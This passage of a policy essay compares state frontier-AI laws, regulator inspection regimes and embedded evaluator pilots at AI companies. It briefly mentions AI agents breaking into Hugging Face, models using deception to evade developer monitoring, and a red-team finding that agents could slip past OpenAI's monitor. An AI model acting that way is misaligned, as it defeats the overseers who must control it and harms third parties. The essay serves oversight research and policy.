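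SB 53 also protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may tell the attorney general or a federal authority if they reasonably believe that the company is breaking the law or creating a specific and substantial danger through catastrophic risk. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Once the employee shows that speaking up contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. Because the state receives only summaries, these employees are probably its best chance of learning what a summary left out.

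### What counts as a critical safety incident

The three states use the same four-part definition:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behavior.

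Only the fourth kind can happen before anyone suffers harm. If a foreign spy agency copied a model's weights and did nothing with them for a year, the theft alone would not be reportable.

California's legislators started with a wider definition. In July 2025, an earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, also called *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), described a bill that covered any unauthorized access to weights, whether or not it hurt anyone. It also covered loss of control that damaged property, and any deceptive evasion of a developer's controls outside a test. Companies would have had to file more reports about events that turned out not to matter, but the state would have heard about some dangers in time to act.

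### What New York adds

The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires much the same framework, release reports and internal-use summaries as SB 53. A new office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, will receive the summaries.

New York gives companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours start when the company determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to reasonably believe so. The second trigger makes it harder for a company to delay its report by putting off its conclusion.

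Large developers must also register by filing a disclosure statement, which they must renew every two years. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current one. The statement gives the company's names and offices, its main owners and three people the state can contact. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) reports that the online registration portal opened on 10 November 2026. A company that fails to file, or fails to correct false information, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, which is trivial for a business of this size.

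The statement registers the company and doesn't have to list its models, but it must contain "all the information required by the office". The office might therefore be able to require each company to list every frontier model it has trained. That would give New York something like the annual list of secret compartments that American intelligence agencies send to Congress. A company might object that the legislature meant only basic business details.

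The office's power to make rules could matter more. It can write rules to carry out the Act, and it may consider further reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. The Act's examples include information about what happened after an incident. The office could presumably require fuller internal-use summaries, with the test results attached. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reports the governor's remark that the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". Such a requirement would be harder to justify under a clause about reporting and publication.

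The department divides the cost of running the law among the large developers, so the office doesn't depend entirely on the state's general budget. California's law has no such charge.

California and Illinois protect whistleblowers, but New York's law has no provisions on the subject, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

### The Illinois audit

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Most of it, including registration, fees and 72-hour incident reports, takes effect at the start of 2027. The framework requirement follows a year later. Large frontier developers must also hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large frontier developers, whichever is later.

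The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires the auditor to be competent and to employ or contract with people who know frontier-model safety. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but may not make payment depend on the result.

The auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the law. But the company may ban or limit note-taking and copying, require the auditor to read documents on its premises, and impose confidentiality. Senate staff worked under similar conditions on the CIA's computers in Virginia. The restrictions have a legitimate purpose, but an auditor who can't take notes may struggle to defend a finding that the company disputes.

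The law gives the auditor access to "materials" but doesn't mention running the model or interviewing staff, although an auditor would almost certainly need to talk to staff to assess a company's internal controls. It also limits the audit to one section of the law, which covers the framework, release reports, internal-use summaries and false statements. The auditor will look at how the company handles incidents, because the framework must describe this. But incident reporting falls under another section, so the law doesn't directly require the auditor to check that the company reported every incident.

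The auditor's report must state whether the company has substantially complied and describe any material deviations. It must also assess internal controls in detail and explain what kind of information the auditor reviewed. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

Law firms disagree about which version of the audit report the state receives. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) says that the company must provide "the audit report" to the state, while Wilson Sonsini says that it provides the redacted one. The statute supports Wilson Sonsini. The company must send the redacted report to the emergency management agency and the attorney general, and if they ask for access to the report, they get it "with redactions" too, so they will see the same version that the company posts on its website. The company may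 redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws.

Illinois exempts from its freedom of information law any unredacted audit report "in the possession of" the agency or the attorney general. The drafters evidently thought the state might sometimes hold one, perhaps because a company had volunteered it or the attorney general had obtained it during a lawsuit. The exemption keeps such a copy confidential but doesn't give anyone a right to obtain it.

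| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit January 2028 |
| Critical safety incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Internal-use summaries | Every three months, or a reasonable schedule the company specifies | Every three months, or a reasonable schedule the office agrees to | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule |
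| Registration and fees | No | Yes | Yes |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Highest penalty per main violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

### Can a state demand the evidence?

None of the three laws empowers officials to demand the tests behind a summary, run a model themselves or enter a company's premises. New York and Illinois require each company to name a contact for the state's inquiries, but neither law requires an answer.

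Officials who wanted the evidence would have to rely on powers outside these three laws. Attorneys general can generally subpoena documents and testimony when they investigate a suspected breach of state law, and once they sue they can seek evidence through the court. All three laws leave companies' duties under other laws in place. They also require companies to keep the unredacted originals of published documents for five years, so the originals would be available to subpoena. On 17 November 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

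New York's Act doesn't settle whether the state's financial regulator may investigate an AI company as it would a bank. The law firm Alston & Bird wrote in January 2026 that the regulator had gained direct authority over large AI developers, including those outside finance. The Act lets the regulator's new office review reports, make rules and, after a hearing, penalize failures to register or pay. If the regulator also tried to use its bank-investigation powers on an AI company, the company would probably challenge it in court.

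General powers are useful after something has gone wrong. An attorney general normally needs a reason to open an investigation, and a reassuring summary isn't one. Subpoenas are also an awkward way to get a model tested, because a state would have to argue in court for the weights and again for a minimum computing capacity. The AI Office can ask for both under rules written for that purpose.

### What the legislatures took out

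Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have come much closer to an inspection regime. It would have required developers to hire outside auditors and allowed the attorney general to request unredacted copies of their records. Newsom vetoed it in 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest models, regardless of how they were used, and might give the public a false sense of security.

SB 53 began with fewer powers and then lost some of them. In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added annual outside audits, starting in 2030 to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow. The legislature had dropped the audits by September. It also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and replaced public internal-use assessments with confidential summaries. The committee said that these and other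 changes were meant to address opponents' concerns.

Anthropic's letter praised the bill for using disclosure to put into practice the working group's principle of "trust but verify". Without an audit, though, whoever reads the disclosures has to do the verifying. Only a few state officials read an internal-use summary, and they cannot see the underlying tests.

New York's bill also lost an outside audit during drafting. The version the legislature passed in 2025 still had penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and it protected whistleblowers, including contractors. According to the law firm Davis Polk, Governor Kathy Hochul approved it that December on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law. She signed the final text on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Not all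 the changes favored the companies. The earlier threshold for serious harm was at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), while the final law covers risks to just over 50 people.

### Federal audits by agreement

The federal government has since taken up outside audits through the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments agreed with the companies and signed on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month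 later, so the companies must choose their auditors before they know those standards.

The companies will thus have auditors a year before Illinois requires them. But a company can abandon a voluntary commitment without paying a fine. If it wrote the audit into its published framework, California could penalize it for failing to follow through, at least until it changed the framework.

The accord probably won't replace the Illinois audit, because Illinois will accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its own law only if that standard requires outside audits at least as strict as its own. In July 2026, Wilson Sonsini thought the audit requirement might expose the Illinois law to a federal challenge, which the California and New York laws had not yet faced. Such a challenge would now be more awkward, since the administration has itself asked companies to hire auditors.

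### Can anyone check a summary?

The main objection to self-reporting is that nobody can check a summary without the evidence behind it. A company that reports little catastrophic risk from internal use of its newest model may have spent a month trying to make the model misbehave, or it may have run one weak test, and the summary could look the same either way. Even with access to OpenAI's o3, METR's testers lacked information they needed, and the Senate had to read the CIA's cables to learn that the agency's briefings were misleading.

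Supporters can reply that penalties and audits provide a check on what companies report. A company that claims to have run tests it never ran is lying to the state, and any engineer who knows this can report it with legal protection in two of the three states. In Illinois, an outside auditor will also read the original documents. Cooley describes the audit as a shift from self-reporting to verification, in which companies must show that their safeguards work as intended.

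The penalties are the weaker part of this reply. A fine of $1 million is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer, and a far smaller share for the biggest. The EU's maximum fine is 3% of revenue. Fines for separate violations could add up, and a lawsuit for deceiving the state would embarrass a company that relies on its customers' trust. But someone has to discover the falsehood first, and the company can then argue that it made a reasonable mistake in good faith. The fines for false statements and unreported incidents apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller company with a frontier model must also report a critical safety incident, but none of the three laws sets a fine if it doesn't.

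The audit is more promising, even with redactions. A company would struggle to justify redacting the finding that "the developer has not substantially complied" as a trade secret. It must also describe what kind of information it has removed and why, as far as it safely can. Cooley warns clients that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators", and advises them to review how legal privilege applies to the audit. Companies' lawyers evidently expect regulators to find the reports useful. Officials in California and New York can also read the published versions, so one state's audit may help all three.

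The audit's larger weakness is that it checks only whether a company followed the law and the framework it wrote for itself. A company with lax thresholds could pass every year, while one that set strict rules and missed one could end up with a "material deviation" on its website. Such an audit can show that a summary is honest without showing that the model is safe. Illinois could narrow the gap by letting its own officials read the full report in a secure room, without disclosing more to the public than the law does now.

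### How the laws do on the six tests

The states do best at getting information without having to request it. Companies send them internal-use summaries every few months, much like the regular briefings Congress gets on secret programs, and the AI Act has no close equivalent. But a company does not have to disclose that a new model exists, and it can leave many accidents that hurt nobody unreported.

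The laws also cover unreleased models fairly well. The framework and the summaries both deal with internal use, and a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a large enough model. The extent of this coverage depends partly on terms the laws don't define, such as using a model "extensively" inside the company.

Secrets should be reasonably safe, mainly because the states hold so few. All three restrict access to internal-use summaries, though none requires a security clearance. New York's clause exempting these summaries from public disclosure seems to cite the wrong section of the Act. It refers to section 1421, but the duty to send the summaries is in section 1422. A judge would probably read the clause as intended, but the legislature could easily correct the reference.

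The states have much weaker remedies than the Commission. They can seek fines, but none of the three laws lets officials order a dangerous model off the market. Each state sends its legislature an annual report that anonymizes and combines information about incidents, and may also pass on some individual reports.

The laws are weakest on access to original records, staff and premises. California and New York receive companies' descriptions of their tests but have no special right to see the tests themselves. Illinois provides for an outside auditor to read the originals, but the company hires the auditor's firm, sets the rules for reading them and redacts the report the state receives. A state official who doubts a summary can write to the company's named contact or wait for an employee to come forward, whereas an inspector general can enter an agency and question anyone there.

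## The view that inspectors must work inside the company

A regulator that requests information in writing sees only what the company sends back. An inspector inside the building may also find an abandoned test or hear two engineers disagree about whether a model is safe to use, which nobody outside would know to ask about. People who hold this view think only on-site inspection comes close to what an inspector general can do at an intelligence agency.

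Supporters of this view also point out that a company makes important decisions long before it releases a model, including how to train it, what to reward it for and which internal jobs to give it. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues that many of the worst risks come from such choices, so an overseer should watch the company itself and not just its models. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) makes a similar case for evaluators with roughly an employee's access, who can observe models during training, follow the decisions behind them and speak directly to staff.

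### What the inspectors would be allowed to do

Leicht wants an independent organization to keep a few people inside each leading company at all times. They would read its internal chat, look through logs, eat in the cafeteria and ask executives for meetings. After a serious incident, they would investigate and tell the government what happened and what the company should change.

He would use outside evaluators rather than government employees. He thinks the US government lacks the expertise. He also thinks several departments are fighting over AI policy, so a team in one could be sidelined if another won. AI researchers already know and trust the outside evaluators, and he considers it too intrusive for officials to sit in private companies every day. His evaluators could not give orders. If they saw something alarming, they would call an official, who would decide what to do.

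Leicht doubts that Congress will legislate soon, so he would have the White House start by asking companies to let the evaluators in. He concedes that people who distrust the administration won't like this. A request would also give the evaluators no right of access that a court could enforce.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes "Whole-Lab Inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work in each other's AI companies to check that both countries were keeping an agreement to slow AI development. They could question employees and examine hardware. They would have read-only access to company communications, work logs, code and records of computing use, and could use AI agents to search these records for violations. The purpose is closer to arms control than to ordinary regulation, but according to the article, a government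 could introduce the same inspections at home first.

In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), Peter Wills proposes a system modeled on banking supervision. Supervisors would have broad rights to information and wide discretion over how to use it, including the power to block, delay or reverse a model's release. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), Kwon and Casper contrast AI companies, which disclose little about internal use, with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data in real time.

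### Nuclear plants and the hole at Davis-Besse

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has kept resident inspectors at nuclear power plants since the late 1970s. It has long assigned at least two to each site. They have offices at the plant, live nearby and can stay at one site for up to seven years.

Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspectors' right of access comes from the agency's regulations, which bind any company that wants a license to run a reactor. Section 50.70 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires the company to open its records, premises and activities to inspection, and to give the inspectors rent-free offices where nobody can watch or overhear them. Inspectors who have met the plant's security and radiation rules must have "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to that of regular employees. Staff may not warn one another that an inspector is on the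 way. Another NRC rule lets inspectors talk with workers in private.

A resident's day often starts in the control room, reviewing the operators' logs and checking the status of the safety equipment. Residents attend the plant's planning meetings, walk through the buildings, watch tests and repairs, and read the reports that staff file when something goes wrong. They can call in specialists from the NRC's regional office. They don't run the plant and can't shut it down themselves, but the NRC can order a shutdown. The NRC also publishes most of their inspection reports.

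All this was in place at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, when workers found a cavity about the size of a football in the steel reactor vessel in March 2002. Water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle on top of the vessel and corroded the steel for years. At that spot, only a stainless steel lining well under half an inch thick still held in the reactor's high-pressure cooling water.

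The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2004 that the NRC should have found or prevented the corrosion. The resident inspectors knew that boric acid had built up on the vessel head and had clogged air monitors, but they did not recognize how serious these signs were. An NRC task force had concluded in 2002 that the agency failed to connect what it knew about the plant with what it knew about similar leaks elsewhere.

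In late 2001, NRC staff worried about cracked nozzles at plants like Davis-Besse drafted an order to shut it down by the end of the year for an inspection, but the agency let it run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general found that the agency did so largely to spare the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, financial harm, although the NRC's chairman disputed the finding. NRC inspectors had offices in the plant, but company employees still gave the agency false information about the reactor vessel. FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary later admitted this and agreed in 2006 to pay $28 million.

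### Banks and the warnings at Silicon Valley Bank

Bank examiners are the better comparison in some ways, because the evidence at a bank, as at an AI company, is mostly documents, data and conversations. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has long stationed examiners inside the largest ones. The Federal Reserve supervises the companies that own these banks, and in 2014 it had 15 to 20 people assigned exclusively to each of the eight largest of those companies.

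Federal law lets a national bank examiner make "a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank" and question its officers and agents under oath. Examiners read daily and weekly reports on the bank's risks, meet regularly with its managers, and occasionally study one subject closely, such as how the bank would pay its depositors in a panic. When they find a problem, they write a formal finding that requires the bank to fix it. A bank can also show examiners its lawyers' advice without losing the right to withhold it from others, a protection that would matter to AI companies too.

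In return, examiners keep nearly everything secret. Regulators treat the findings and ratings as government property that even the bank may not publish. An examiner who reveals a borrower's name without permission commits a federal crime, but the law exempts disclosures directed by Congress or an authorized committee. American law therefore already has a way for inspectors to keep a company's secrets from the public and still give them to a legislature.

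Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, a day after its customers tried to withdraw $42 billion. Its assets had tripled between 2019 and 2021, and it had put much of the money into long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose. The bank was not one of the eight giant banks, so its failure is better evidence about bank supervision in general than about examiners who work inside banks full time.

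The Federal Reserve published a review of its own conduct that April, led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. The review found that supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses as it grew, and had not made the bank fix the problems they did find quickly enough. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers. Barr also blamed looser rules and a policy shift that had made supervisors less assertive. Depositors learned of the supervisors' findings only after the bank failed, when the Federal Reserve took the unusual step of publishing the confidential records.

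In both cases, the overseers already had much of the information they needed. Inspectors at Davis-Besse didn't understand what they saw, and examiners in California understood much of it but acted too slowly. An AI inspector would have a harder job, because banks and reactors have had standard safety measures for decades, and AI models have no agreed one. The inspectors would therefore have to be experts, and their agency would have to be willing to act on their judgment even when that costs a company money.

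### When EU officials can enter a building

Other EU laws already give officials rights of entry. Under Article 69 of the Digital Services Act, European Commission officials inspecting the largest online platforms and search engines may enter their premises, copy records, seal rooms and require the company to explain its algorithms and data handling. They may also ask any member of staff about facts or documents relevant to the inspection. If the company resists, the member state must help, with the police if necessary. Interviews outside an inspection fall under Article 68 and require the person's consent.

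The EU's product safety rules go further by providing for unannounced inspections. Article 14 of Regulation 2019/1020 requires each member state to let its market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale, carry out these inspections and enter any premises a company uses for its business.

The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models appears to contain nothing similar. Article 94 gives model developers the procedural rights in Regulation 2019/1020, but no article in the chapter gives the Commission the powers in Article 14 of that regulation. CCIA Europe relied on this gap when it argued that the regulation grants powers over AI systems and not over models.

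Article 75 of the Act may give the AI Office another way to enter a developer's offices. It applies when the same company makes both a model and an AI system, the Act's term for a finished product, such as a chatbot, built on a model. The AI Office then has "all the powers of a market surveillance authority" over the system. The 2026 Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the EU's digital laws, appears to keep these powers and to make the AI Office the only supervisor of most such systems. If so, its officials could probably enter to check a chatbot and read records about the model underneath it. The developer would argue that the inspection should cover only the chatbot, and the power might not apply to a model without a product built on it.

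Geography limits all these powers. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, where EU officials have no right to enter their offices. An inspection in Dublin or Paris would give officials access only to local staff and the files those staff could open. For the EU, remote access to weights and code may therefore be more useful than a right to enter premises. Placing inspectors alongside the main research teams would require an American law or the companies' permission.

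### An American bill and government testing by consent

The bill in Congress closest to such a law is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy and require developers of the most advanced systems to take part. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, and could not release a system without complying. Violations would carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

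The bill would not station anyone inside a company. Kwon and Casper point out that its enforcement provisions apply only when a company releases a system, so a company that kept its best model for internal use would face no penalty. Officials would also need to know which companies to ask. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

An American law that sent inspectors into AI companies would also raise a constitutional question. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if a business refuses to let them in. The Court makes an exception for a few closely regulated industries, but AI is unlikely to count as one yet. Nuclear plant operators accept inspectors as a condition of their licenses. Because AI developers don't need a license, Congress would probably have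 to require one or provide for warrants.

Governments test AI models mostly because companies let them. The main testers are Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had worked with both and with private testers, and that outside assessors had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates for release. Outsiders can therefore see a model before the public does, but the company chooses which model, when and for how long. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Washington policy institute IAPS, concludes that CAISI and private testers such as METR lack the time and access they need to test rigorously. UK AISI describes a better approach in which testing would continue through a model's life, for example whenever a model in training overtook the best existing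 ones, though someone would have to tell the testers when that happened.

Companies' consent to government testing may also be less voluntary in the United States than it used to be. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly blocking releases of new models on criteria it had not specified. A company whose release could be blocked has good reason to welcome government testers, but neither it nor the public can tell what standard the testers are applying.

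Some proposals would build up private inspectors instead. In January 2026 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit founded by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits. Each level gives auditors more access and time than the one below it. The lowest is a time-limited examination of a particular system, much like the outside testing that companies already arrange. The highest is continuous verification designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors, and strong enough to support an international treaty. AVERI's paper, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), argues that with private auditors, governments would not have to supply all the expertise themselves.

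The levels are useful because "audit" can mean many different things. Illinois's annual audit, in which a firm reads documents under conditions the company sets, would probably rank near the bottom. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would license independent verification organizations to judge whether a company's safety framework keeps catastrophic risk acceptably low. An article in Fortune (2026) praises the bill for creating a market that would draw engineers into the work. But the license alone would not give verifiers a right to enter the company, and the scheme's value would depend on what they could see once a company hired them.

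### Three weeks inside OpenAI

The best evidence about what insiders can find comes from a visit that no law required. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes how one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent 21 July to 11 August 2026 testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. They could read OpenAI's internal code and documentation and the monitor's instructions and settings, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. According to *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026), they had an escort and worked on OpenAI computers that stayed on the premises.

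The researchers found gaps in the monitoring and described them in a 61-page internal report for OpenAI's researchers and security staff. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they have not checked this. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published a week after the public account of the visit, describes a layered system in which automated monitors and AI investigators come before a human response. OpenAI now monitors every evaluation and every reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for good results) for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Some changes were under way when the visiting researchers arrived, so they can't take credit for all of them.

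Two people learned in three weeks what no state official could have learned from a summary. They knew what to look for, and they could ask the engineers who had built the system. But they examined only one system, and OpenAI had invited them and had strong reasons to want the flaws found. It also redacted some technical details from the public version. An unwelcome inspector might have waited longer for answers.

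Time matters as much as access. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate on its premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says they had six days in total, up from the two OpenAI had first planned. Leicht complains that the investigators then had to explain everything they hadn't been allowed to do.

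Companies have since promised longer stays. Nolan's *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made this pledge in September. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" the same month. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work with such access and would publish its risk assessments. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members use Anthropic's equipment and offices, and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

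OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four outside groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their developer's control during training, testing and internal use.

The terms give assessors less access than an employee has. Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal chat and that only two of the groups seem free to talk to staff. If an employee contacts Apollo's team without OpenAI's advance approval, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for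 this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's publication terms. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may say publicly when OpenAI has declined to confirm something, and how this limits Apollo's conclusions. This right resembles the inspector general's duty to tell Congress about obstruction, and Apollo has apparently already used it. In early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to reach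 a conclusion.

| Arrangement | Who the inspectors work for | Talking to staff | Who can order a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear resident inspectors | NRC | Freely, and in private | NRC |
| Examiners at the largest banks | Federal regulators | Freely, under oath if needed | Federal regulators |
| Whole-Lab Inspection (proposed) | US and Chinese governments | Can question employees | The governments, under their agreement |
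| Leicht's evaluators (proposed) | Independent organizations | Can ask for meetings | The company, at the government's request |
| Apollo's pilot at OpenAI | Apollo | Approved staff; others with OpenAI's involvement | OpenAI |

A nuclear inspector who needed the plant's approval to talk to a welder could not do the job well. OpenAI can reasonably want to know who is discussing its secrets with outsiders, but employees with something awkward to report will be the least willing to talk while the company is listening.

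### Leaks, capture and cost

Anyone who can read a company's code and messages could leak them, sell them or fall for a hacker's email. CCIA Europe adds that an expert who examines several rival companies may unintentionally pass one company's secrets to another. AI Frontiers replies that AI companies' secrets already leak through job changes, gossip and spying, so foreign inspectors would not make matters much worse. This is a weak argument, because existing leaks don't justify giving more people access, and inspectors would add more to the risk at a company that had improved its security.

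A better reply is that working on site can reduce the danger. Inspectors who read code on the company's own computers don't need to take away a copy of the weights. Apollo Research argues that outsiders can review sensitive material and publish only their conclusions. Bank examiners have done something like this for generations, and they can be prosecuted for disclosing what they see. The drawback is that the company could see what inspectors are reading, as the CIA could when Senate staff worked on its computers in Virginia. It would help to give inspectors a private office where they can lock up their notes, as nuclear inspectors have.

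Capture, in which overseers come to favor the companies they oversee, is the more serious objection. Inspectors who share a building with engineers for years will start to like them and may hope for a job at the company. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision, and one employee reported seeing capture set in within three weeks on the job. Wills suggests moving supervisors between companies at least every five years and making them wait several years before joining one they supervised. He also suggests having them compare several companies on one subject, which makes it easier to notice when one is being allowed to do something it shouldn't.

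Another problem with private evaluators is that the company may be paying them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, though Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better. A company might also buy its evaluator. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI had considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Leicht thinks capture is worse while companies can choose whether to admit evaluators, and that a government mandate would let evaluators be tougher. He admits that someone in government would then have to oversee the evaluators, which he calls an open problem.

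Cost seems the easiest objection to answer. An inspectorate need not cost nearly as much as the $1 billion or more that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest over five years in building capacity for such work. Perhaps half a dozen American companies are near the front of the field, compared with more than fifty nuclear plant sites. Placing twenty inspectors at each company would take 120 people, who would cost $60 million a year even at $500,000 each. The companies could pay for them through fees, as nuclear plants and large banks do.

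Finding those 120 people would be harder. They would need to understand the most advanced models about as well as the people building them, and anyone with that knowledge can earn far more at the companies. Among outside organizations, Leicht considers METR the closest to being able to do the whole job. He says Apollo Research is making progress, but thinks the others are far from it. RAND, which studied seven American security regimes for lessons on protecting AI companies, warns that overly strict requirements can shut out small firms, which is a reason to send inspectors only to the largest developers. Britain's bank supervisors mostly work from their own offices, so some of the inspectors could probably do the same if they had a permanent right to read a company's systems and call its staff. They would still need to visit the company for sensitive work on model weights, for incidents,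 and often enough that employees knew who they were.

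## The view that a legislature needs access of its own

An inspector who finds something alarming at an AI company reports it to an agency, which decides whether to tell anyone else. Some legislators, most of them American, want AI companies to answer directly to Congress as well, regardless of what a regulator learns.

One argument for this view is that most regulators belong to the executive branch, which can tell them to go easy on a company that it wants to succeed or whose models it wants to use. New York's governor appoints the head of the state department that will read AI companies' reports, and the EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission. Voters do elect the attorneys general who enforce the three American state laws, but few people will vote for one because of AI.

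Regulators also have to work with the rules that legislators give them. California's SB 53 doesn't require companies to report a theft of model weights that hurts nobody. A state official who heard about such a theft could not change the law to require reports of future ones. Legislators could, but they would first have to learn that such thefts happen. A regulator mainly needs to know whether a company complied, but a legislature also needs to know whether compliance is enough and whether the regulator is doing its job.

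### Who wants this, and what they ask for

In August 2026, Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, asked House Speaker Mike Johnson for public hearings on the recent break-ins by AI agents. He wrote in the letter, which his office published, that Congress had "completely failed to respond" to the threats from AI and that the heads of the largest companies should answer questions under oath. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator who co-sponsored the bill for a federal testing program, has demanded OpenAI's internal communications about the Hugging Face break-in.

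Neither appears to have proposed the closest equivalent to intelligence oversight, which would require AI companies to brief a small group of legislators or staff with security clearances. Public hearings are a poor place to discuss a company's secrets.

Closed sessions have some precedents. Senators received a classified briefing on AI in July 2023, although the speakers were government officials. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) reports that in November 2026 three House committees, including the Intelligence Committee, were preparing to interview Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, in a matter concerning export controls. Senator Andy Kim called for a classified Senate briefing on the same matter. The House Intelligence Committee already has cleared staff and secure rooms, so it could hear an AI company's secrets without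 a new law, provided it could connect them to the subjects it covers.

### Subpoenas and contempt

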